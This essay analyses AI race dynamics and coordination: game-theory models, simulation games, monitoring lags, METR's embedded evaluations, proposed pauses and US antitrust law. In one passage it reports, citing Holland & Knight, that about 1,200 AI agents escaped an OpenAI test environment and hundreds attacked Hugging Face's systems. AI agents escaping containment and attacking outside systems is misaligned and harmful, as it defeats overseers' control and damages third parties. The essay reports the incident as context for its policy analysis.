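*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 written scenarios, each a single choice in a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Each model played against itself. The models chose the option that was best for both sides together 61% of the time overall, 57% of the time in stag hunts and 47% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas.

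The models differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91% of the time. Much of their cooperation therefore depends on reading a description of what is at stake, and a test that used only a table of payoffs, as most theories of AI races do, would have missed it.

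Cobben and colleagues then tested five rule changes on six of the models. Binding contracts raised the share of cooperative choices by only 3 percentage points from a baseline of 62%. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised it by 31 points. This fits the earlier argument that two companies with matching pledges may need an outsider to get them started. But each change was just a passage added to the prompt, so the mediator's effect may partly reflect how readily language models follow recommendations.

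Contracts and messages made outcomes worse in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each would rather go straight if the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both. Crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages, because models that expected the other driver to swerve often went straight. Similarly, a developer's promise to hold back could lead a rival to race if that rival wants to race only when nobody else does.

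### Role-play with talks and secrets

The role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising includes much of what the laboratory race leaves out. Two teams represent states and two represent technology companies, usually with two or three players each. In each turn, the teams negotiate, choose up to two policies and divide their research effort, and they may keep some actions secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. At least 39 included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so, and AI companies hosted four of the games.

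Companies usually ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in their own research. Cooperation usually came only when a government imposed it, for example by nationalising a company or partnering with it. Teams that waited until the end to negotiate mostly failed to find acceptable terms, and they often broke the agreements they did reach. In one example, the team playing Microsoft signed a treaty not to advance AI capabilities before completing all safety research, then secretly kept advancing them.

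In the games, a race between the companies almost always developed when all research was public, but in Gan's model immediate publication removes the reason to race. The teams also often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, on the final turn, so there was rarely the single winner that many race models assume.

This evidence is detailed but not rigorous, because it comes from the memories of three facilitators, who had helped design the game and filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not count the agreements that teams made or broke. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which partly explains how often they raced. The broken agreements are more informative, since the rules allowed teams to cheat but did not require it.

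## Whether developers can see what their rivals are doing

In the role-playing games, a team could sign a treaty and secretly break it because nobody could see inside its laboratory. Real developers could do the same. A company willing to match its rivals' restraint has to find out whether they have slowed down. Test scores show how capable a rival's systems are, but not whether it is training models faster than it promised. An inspector could confirm that training has stopped without revealing how good the rival's best model is. In the game-theory models, learning about a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous, while learning about its conduct usually makes restraint easier.

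### Learning how strong a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which developers know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's at all. For two developers, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What developers know | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

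As before, a larger μ means that capability matters more and corner-cutting less.

A developer that knows nothing about its position has to choose its precautions for an average race. If enmity is 1 and both developers start at full safety, a developer that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a one-percentage-point risk of disaster. That averages out to a loss of half a point, which cancels the gain, so the developer has no reason to cut.

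In this example, telling both developers where they stand can only add risk. A leader that learns it is only 0.1 ahead must cut its safety to 0.1 to stay in front, which makes disaster 90% likely. A leader that learns it is far ahead can take full precautions, but it would have taken them without knowing its lead.

If developers know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, so a disaster requires all of them to be weak. If they also know each other's capabilities, a disaster can happen whenever the top two are close in capability. As μ grows, the chance that all developers are weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. With two developers, doubling a large μ cuts the risk to a quarter if capabilities are private, but only to about half if they are public. When μ and enmity are both low, public information can be safer, as in the table's last column.

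*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. It finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can make states compete less if they discover they are far apart, or harder if they discover they are close. Races are also usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead brings a larger chance of victory. Armstrong's race is as decisive as possible, because the highest score always wins.

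The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so better information about capability would probably reveal a close race more often than a hopeless one. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could defend complete ignorance about capability as a fairly realistic assumption, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies can't return to that ignorance now that they can test one another's products as soon as they come out, and what remains hidden is mostly unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues suggest keeping knowledge about capability secret when enmity is high or capability matters a great deal, but they warn that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

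### A head start that nobody sees

Rivals trying to coordinate their pace need to know about each other's conduct. In the main model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm immediately sees when the other speeds up. The paper then drops this assumption and has each new AI model stay inside the firm for a fixed time, *L*, before customers and the rival see it. *L* is the monitoring lag, the time between a firm's change of conduct and its rival's discovery of it. Until its release, the new AI model earns nothing and creates no danger.

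Each firm paces until it sees something inconsistent with its rival pacing, and then it races. Suppose A secretly starts racing. B keeps pacing for a time *L*, because the models A releases during that time were built before it cheated. B races once it finds out, but it never closes the gap because both firms are then at full speed. A's lead is (1 − *g*)*L*, its extra speed multiplied by the time its racing went unnoticed.

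Whether cheating pays depends on how long the lag is. If the hazard above the safety threshold is a constant λ, the paper's formula for the value of cheating becomes

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*kL*))/*k* + e^(−*kL*)/*m*,

where *k* = *r* + λ − α + β*g* and *m* = *r* + λ − α + β. The first term is what the cheat earns while its rival still paces, and the second is what it earns after the rival starts racing. Both count from the moment the first secret work reaches customers.

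The earlier worked example had α at 2, β at 1, *r* at 3 and *g* at one half. With those values and a constant hazard of 0.9,

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

Pacing is worth 0.40. If the rival discovers the cheating at once, cheating is worth only 1/2.9, or 0.345. As the lag grows, the value of cheating rises towards 1/2.4, or 0.417, and it passes 0.40 when *L* is about 0.61. So pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than about 0.61 units of the model's time. This figure is a calculation from the paper's formula, not a result that the paper reports. Repeating it for other hazards gives:

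| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at every lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Pacing survives at every lag |

Rivals who fear the technology more can therefore tolerate poorer monitoring. Good monitoring matters most when the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. In this part of the paper, racing remains an equilibrium however short the monitoring lag is, so a short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

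The length of the 0.61-unit limit in practice depends on how fast progress raises profits. If one unit is a year, the limit is about seven months, and a firm's own progress at full speed multiplies its profits by about seven in a year. Dividing the example's rates by ten, as earlier, makes one unit ten years and the limit about six years. A delay of a few months between finishing a model and releasing it would then hardly matter. It would matter a great deal if AI began to speed up its own development, because a company could make much more progress in those months.

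The temptation to cheat is also small in this example, since even a firm whose rival never discovered its cheating would gain only about 4% over pacing. A modest loss from breaking its word, such as employees resigning in protest, could keep a firm pacing well beyond the limit.

The assumption that a model can do harm only after its release already looks doubtful. In a 2026 analysis of pacing agreements, the law firm Holland & Knight says that about 1,200 AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI in July, and hundreds of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents were running an internal research model. The possibility of harm before release makes secret racing more dangerous for everyone, including the cheat, which should discourage it. But a company can also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which makes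 secret racing more rewarding. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### When faster news makes a firm wait

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows that faster news about a rival's conduct does not always help. In their model, news that a firm has stopped arrives after a random delay. If each firm knows that the other is rational, faster news only makes them more likely to stop. In the main numerical example, both firms stop in every equilibrium as long as the news takes less than 15 units of time on average to arrive.

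This changes when firms doubt that their rivals will ever stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8.3% chance that the other is rational rather than a type that never stops, and rational firms plan to stop together immediately. A firm could instead keep racing until it hears that its rival has stopped. If the rival never stops, waiting spares the firm a pointless sacrifice, a benefit of 0.40 after weighting by the chance that the rival is this type. If the rival did stop, the firm needlessly prolongs the danger until the news arrives. Faster news shortens that wait, so a firm loses less by demanding proof before it stops.

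A firm could also stop first and hope that a rational rival will follow. In that case faster news helps, because the rival follows sooner. The expected gain has to exceed the same 0.40, since stopping first is a wasted sacrifice if the rival never stops. The formulas in *Racing to Ruin* give these values:

| Average delay of the news | Expected cost of waiting for proof | Expected gain from stopping first | What rational firms can do |
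|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.08 | Stop together at once, or race forever |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | Only race forever |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.42 | One can stop first and the other can follow |

With an average delay of 4, a firm loses more by waiting for proof than it gains, so a plan to stop together holds. Once the delay falls below about 2.3, each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first, and the plan fails. Stopping becomes possible again when the delay falls below about 0.56, because a firm then gains by stopping first. But at this level of trust, even with instant news, Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still about 30%.

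In this example, better monitoring can leave rational firms without a way to stop only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. There is therefore still a case for monitoring, but a small improvement could leave companies that barely trust each other worse off. They would need either much faster news of each other's actions or a reason not to wait, such as a penalty for missing an agreed date.

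### Why a pause becomes harder to police

The monitoring lag is only part of the problem, because discovering what a rival is doing is useful only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) examines how that time shrinks during a pause. In its model, two governments, a leader and a follower, stop capability research but continue safety research. As in the bargaining section, each government gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from getting ahead undetected.

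If the follower cheats, inspectors detect the cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the leader has *w* months before the follower catches up. The chance that inspectors detect nothing in that time is e^(−*mw*). If they detect the cheating in time, the leader restarts and the follower gets 1.0 from the race. Otherwise the follower gets 3.2. Cheating is therefore worth 1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*) on average, and complying is at least as good when *mw* is 0.383 or more.

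At the start of the pause, *w* is 12 months, so inspectors need a rate of only about 0.032 a month. At that rate, they would take 31 months on average to discover a cheat, and would discover only 32% of cheats in time. This is enough to deter the follower because it would lose so much if an attempt failed. But a government might reasonably want more than deterrence, since 68% of attempts would still succeed. Getting that figure below 10% would take six times as much monitoring. Each country would lose about 5.2 as a result, more than three times the 1.5 that it gains from the pause.

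As the bargaining section explained, the follower's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so *w* shrinks even though the gap between the two countries' AI systems does not. After a year, *w* is down to 8.6 months, and an inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating, which was fast enough at the start, would be too slow. To keep deterring the follower, the countries have to raise *m*, and once *w* drops below 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

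How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month at which the countries would keep to the pause voluntarily |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Chips double every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
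| The follower has as many chips as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

The follower in the last row has as many chips as the leader. Unlike the follower in the main example, it does not depend on the leader's ideas, and it can catch up in 4.4 months. If two countries are level, one that cheats is ahead immediately, and monitoring cannot deter it unless a decisive advantage requires a longer lead. If it requires a lead of 12 months of full-speed progress, the pause can last 12.4 months. Gan's players are countries, but the leading American companies are also close together and would probably need to check on each other more often than a clear leader and follower would. Companies may have less to fear from a rival's temporary lead than governments do, though.

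Deterrence also fails if the leader would not carry out its threat to restart. In Gan's example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting while the follower advances is worth only 0.6. But that example assumes mild risks. In the AI Futures Project scenario behind his estimates of catch-up time, a race between the two countries carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so the prospect of discovery does not deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough that the leader would carry out its threat. Growth in computing power then ends the agreement at month 10.4. A pause between these countries could therefore be least stable at the beginning, when the technology is most dangerous.

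Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that both sides always believe them. He counts the resources that monitoring uses, but not the harm from revealing secrets to a rival. He cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten security. AI developers would face the same difficulty if inspections of their conduct also revealed their capabilities.

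### What outsiders can check now

The first step in Amodei's September proposal is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. According to Holland & Knight, organisations such as METR would have continuing, employee-like access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices, and would report incidents as they happened. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

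METR had already examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from the inside for a limited period, in a pilot exercise that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR also reviewed confidential evidence about how well the companies could control their AI agents, and it wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR made public but, according to METR, had no editorial control.

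Other developers have been less open, or open in different ways. METR's *Featured Research* lists xAI among the companies that have provided access to models, but xAI was not one of the four in the pilot. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without either company's involvement. Such tests can show how capable a released model is, but not whether its developer has a stronger one or has slowed down.

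The pilot ran from 16 February to 16 March, and METR published its report on 19 May. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a second round ran from August to October. If these rounds had been the only checks, a company that sped up on 17 March would have had more than four months before the next one. METR did other work with individual companies during that time, including a review for Anthropic and a test of a new OpenAI model, so the gap was probably shorter for some of them. Evaluators who stayed inside a company could notice a change within days or weeks.

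*Cooperating against Catastrophe* names METR as an example of an embedded evaluator that could shorten or remove the monitoring lag. But the lag ends only when the rival finds out, so an evaluator who must keep its findings confidential does not shorten it. METR's pilot concerned the risk that AI agents inside a company might cause harm, so its disclosure rules did not have to provide for informing rivals. A company that had agreed to pace would need to let evaluators tell its competitors if it broke the agreement, even when it would rather they did not. The evaluators could announce the breach without saying how strong the new model was, which would reduce the danger that Armstrong and colleagues associate with knowing rivals' capabilities.

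Embedded evaluators could also make a real slowdown easier to believe. For example, an evaluator who had seen Anthropic's original schedule could have confirmed its six-week training delay immediately. In terms of *Racing to Ruin*, that would shorten the time before a rival learns that a company has stopped. However, companies with little trust in each other might then wait for that confirmation before stopping themselves.

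Companies can also report on their own unreleased models. Regular reports would cut the monitoring lag to roughly the time between reports, if they were complete. OpenAI took a small step in this direction when it decided to publish its progress on perplexity. But a perplexity score shows rivals how capable a company's models are as well as how fast they are improving, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has left out its best model.

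Measuring the use of computing power could reveal a violation even earlier, while a forbidden model was still in training and evaluators had nothing to test. Gan describes how this would work in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited facilities. Inspectors would also need reliable records of how the chips were used, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers, do safety research or train a stronger model.

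| Method | Lag it would shorten | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | From secret progress to its discovery, and from a real stop to its confirmation | Projects they cannot enter, and findings they may not share |
| Reports on unreleased models | From secret progress to the next report | Models that the company leaves out |
| Measuring computing use | From the start of a forbidden training run to its discovery | Undeclared chips, and progress from better methods |

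Not all of these methods have been tried. METR's pilot shows that four large American companies will let outsiders test their internal models, at least for a month. Plan A's inspections are part of a scenario in which the two governments reach their agreement in 2029. The pause in that scenario would last five years, far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example.

Monitoring does not shorten the time a developer needs to restart after it discovers that a rival has cheated. In Gan's example, a restart that takes one month makes the agreement end about four months sooner. A company could keep staff and chips ready for a new training run, but its rivals might see this as a sign that it was about to cheat.

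## Proposed agreements and the antitrust law they meet

Monitoring is useful only if developers have agreed on something to monitor. Researchers and companies have proposed several agreements, each of which would change the race's payoffs, what the players know, which promises bind them, or who is playing. A company can make some of these changes alone, but others require rivals to agree on how fast they will develop their products, and American antitrust law has restricted such agreements since 1890.

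### Sharing the prize or leaving the race

A windfall clause is a promise by the winner of an AI race to share extreme profits, and it changes the developers' payoffs. A calculation from Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows when such a clause would make a race safer.

The leader in their model chooses a safety level of 0.6 when its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the winner must give a fifth of its prize to causes that neither developer cares about, winning is worth 0.8 instead of 1, while losing to a rival whose AI works is still worth 0.5. The follower then has less reason to cut corners on safety, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8, and the risk of disaster falls from 40% to 20%.

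If enmity is 1, the same clause has no effect. A follower that gets nothing if it loses will undercut the leader for even a small prize, so the leader's safety level stays at 0.3. The clause helps such rivals only if they value what the donated money buys. If the winner gives away half the prize and both developers value donated money at half its worth, the leader's safety level rises to 0.45.

Companies also need a reason to sign. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models an AI race in which firms can join an agreement that requires the winner to pay out a large sum. Firms gained from joining in a wide range of cases, and they joined more often when the competition was more dangerous. They rarely wanted to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. But the clause works only if firms believe the winner will pay, and the payment would come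 due when the winner was best able to refuse.

OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to artificial general intelligence and to start assisting it. Keeping that promise would take one developer out of the race. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. In Gan's main calculation, the risk of catastrophe is 22 percentage points lower with two developers racing than with three. Some of that benefit would be lost if the developer that withdrew then helped the leader go faster.

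The promise suits a race with one clear leader. When the leading companies are only a few months apart, several could meet the condition at once, and OpenAI would have to choose which to help. Altman and Brockman's November post for OpenAI also describes a future in which many companies succeed, with no single winner.

### A pause that begins with a failed test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that one developer's discovery of a dangerous capability should stop similar work everywhere. Their scheme has five steps:

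1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and also pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
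5. Developers resume only after reaching a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The third step changes the payoffs most. In the opening section's first table, a developer that finds a danger and stops alone gets 0, but it gets 3 if its rival stops too. Developers therefore have less reason to hide a failed test. The burden shifts to their rivals, who have to stop because of another developer's model. Alaga and Schuett expect those rivals to want to resume first, and warn that a developer that has fallen behind might try to trigger a pause so it can catch up.

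Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a model must be to fail, or which other models count as similar. Companies would be most likely to disagree about these two terms. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold for failure because a pause is so disruptive, but a threshold that is too high would let a dangerous model through.

The scheme comes in four versions. The last column gives the view of Felstead, who has analysed the antitrust risk of each:

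| Version | Who checks and enforces | What it changes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Information, and a company's reputation if it carries on | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, through a contract with penalties | Commitment and payoffs | High |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that has a contract with each developer | Information and commitment | Lower, but still present |
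| Legal requirement | A regulator that can impose fines | Payoffs for every company under the law | Largely gone |

Voluntary pausing is closest to what companies already do, but Alaga and Schuett favor it least. A company that runs its own tests can design them so that its models pass. A contract is stronger, but a developer could still choose to pay the penalty instead of pausing. In the first table, a developer gains 1 more from racing alone than from joint pacing, so the penalty would have to exceed 1 to change its choice.

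Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising. It would apply the same tests to everyone and have enough access to notice some violations. However, each company would be trusting an outsider with decisions that could cost it billions of dollars, and might agree only if its main competitors did too.

### From three steps to five principles

The plan Amodei published in September 2026 has three steps, which need not happen in order. The first, embedded evaluators, mainly changes what the players know. The second, "democratic coordination", would have companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress, which requires commitment. The third, "global coordination", would add China and other authoritarian states as players. A company can take only the first step on its own, and Amodei conceded that parts of the second are "legally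 challenging" and need government support.

By 30 November he was asking for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, sets out his five principles in detail:

| Principle | What companies or regulators would do | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks when they start training a frontier model, start using it internally and release it, and they disclose serious incidents | Information |
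| Testing and auditing | The government or approved outsiders test models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable | Information, and the payoff from racing |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies give independent evaluators access close to that of employees | Information |
| Limit on self-improvement | Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next generation | How quickly a lead can grow |
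| Standards that rise with capability | Regulators can block training or deployment if safeguards do not match a model's capability | The payoff from racing |

The waiting period is the most original of these proposals. It targets a loop in which each model helps to build a better one. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds of that loop a year, and a 60-day wait about six. If a generation takes six months to develop, a 90-day wait still lets the newest model help for half of that time. If AI shortened development to six weeks, the wait would take longer than the work. The rule would therefore restrict companies fairly little now and most if progress accelerated sharply. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod and would let regulators extend it.

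Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days on its own. The shorter wait makes sense in a race, because a company that waited 90 days alone could lose a lead of a few months in a single generation. A wait that applies to every company leaves their order roughly unchanged. It also makes a small lead less valuable, and in Gan's model the race is considerably safer when the reward for arriving early is smaller.

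Companies may find rules about paperwork easier to satisfy than rules about time. thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that a law could define them in a way that is hard for an unwilling company to game. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework to comply with a California law and a separate policy of its own. The principles that let regulators block a model are stronger because they do not depend on a company drawing the right conclusion from its own report.

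### Agreeing on what to measure

Altman and Brockman's post, published the same day, proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers could pass each capability threshold only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, they would have to show above all that they could still monitor their models. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

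In the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, this would be an agreement on where to stop, with conditions for starting again. It would help companies in an assurance game, where each needs to expect the others to stop at the same point. It would do less for companies in a prisoner's dilemma, because the post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026, in Greek).

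Developers who agree on a shared limit also need to agree on how to measure it. OpenAI prefers perplexity, used alongside other tests, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the case for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its perplexity is lower when it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical correct token had a probability of about 37% at 0.99 and 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

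This uncertainty is part of his argument, because a test of hacking or chemistry can detect only the dangers people thought to test for, whereas perplexity tracks the general improvement from which new abilities emerge. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

Comparing companies is the hardest part. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and their errors add up to 800 on the logarithmic scale. One company's software cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its model scores 0.80 per token. The other's cuts it into 1,200, so its model scores 0.67 and appears to have passed a limit of 0.68. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but companies also use different test texts, and a model trained on more computer code will predict code better whatever its general ability.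 PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's head of AI also thinks the companies' scores are not directly comparable.

OpenAI measured its own scores on internal code that outsiders cannot use to check them. Publishing that code would almost certainly give away secrets, and rivals could then train on it. A neutral body might solve this problem if every company let it test unreleased models on a secret collection of text.

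Even if perplexity could be compared perfectly, companies that agreed to limit it could keep racing by improving reasoning, because perplexity measures only the initial training on text. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems right.

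### What Section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover almost any contract, so courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason. Under this rule, the plaintiff must first show that an agreement harms competition. The companies can then argue that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

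Agreements to fix prices or limit output are usually illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. A coordinated pause is at least formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead thinks a court might well put it in this category. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a plaintiff could also describe pacing as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

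The companies would want to argue that their agreement prevents a catastrophe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association similarly defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good, and the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was bad for their profession.

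AI companies could argue that their case is different. An AI catastrophe would harm many people who never bought anything from the companies, and Felstead thinks this might make a court more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. The companies could also present safety as a benefit to competition. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among rivals. AI companies could similarly claim that a disaster would leave no market to compete in. But the Court still struck down the limits, and AI companies can sell their products without agreeing on a pace.

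Involving a third party may help less than Alaga and Schuett hope. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could require its members to pause, and imagine this would avoid the antitrust problem, although they stress that they are not antitrust experts. But the engineers' ban was also an association's rule. Felstead finds separate contracts with a mutual auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement between companies, but under those contracts one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

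The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research ventures from antitrust liability. Courts must judge covered ventures under the rule of reason, and members who notify the government and later lose a case pay for the actual harm instead of three times as much. This could help a joint project on safety research. However, a pacing agreement consists largely of restrictions on members' other research, and the act does not cover such restrictions except where necessary to protect secrets that members contribute to the venture.

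### Why a stronger agreement is easier to prosecute

Felstead argues that the features that keep companies to a pause also help to prove that it is unlawful. A commitment shows that the companies agreed. Duties to notify one another and verify compliance reveal the terms, and penalties for defecting show that the companies meant to be bound. A vague understanding without these features would be harder to prosecute, but rivals could not rely on it.

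Antitrust risk can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the opening section's assurance game, two companies get 3 each if both pace and 1 each if both race, and a company that races alone gets 2. Suppose that pacing together exposes each company to lawsuits with an expected cost of 1.5. Joint pacing is then worth only 1.5 to each, so a company does better to race even if it is certain that its rival will pace. Both companies would still prefer joint pacing to both racing.

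Companies could avoid this problem by pacing without any agreement. Section 1 does not prohibit a company from watching its competitors and responding to what they do, and the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* do only that. But racing is often an equilibrium in that model too, and companies that are already racing need some way to change what they expect of one another. The obvious way is to talk, but a plaintiff can use those conversations as evidence of an agreement.

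On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (another name for xAI) and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They accuse the companies of unlawfully agreeing to slow down, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

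The plaintiffs allege that most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. They also cite the employees' July statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which they present as an early sign of a conspiracy. A game theorist would read that statement as describing a collective action problem.

The plaintiffs complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and their lead lawyer says that AI "could kill us all". As of 19 September, the day after the filing, none of the companies had responded to requests for comment.

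The plaintiffs have at least two difficulties. First, since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, beyond similar behaviour, and supporting an essay that calls for future coordination is different from agreeing on a pace. Second, the plaintiffs have to show harm, although the companies released a series of stronger models that autumn. They could reply that the models would otherwise have been better or come sooner, but this would require knowing the original schedules. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because companies have to consider the cost of defending it.

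### Whether companies need an exemption

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin. A few days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

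Antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic to the request. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because regulations can keep out new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, similarly complained about a few allied companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

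The Justice Department was more welcoming, though it offered no exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of its Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves room for coordination on safety and said that any frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Companies can also use the department's business review process to describe a plan and learn whether the department intends to challenge it.

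Several former enforcers also see no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws already apply to dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that companies can make their products safe without coordinating and that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, the division's former policy director, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. Under that doctrine, courts tolerate a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project.

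Roger Alford, another former official of the division, is more worried. He warns that companies could face charges of colluding on quality if they agreed not to deploy safety measures. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A common safety standard could create the same problem if companies treated it as a maximum.

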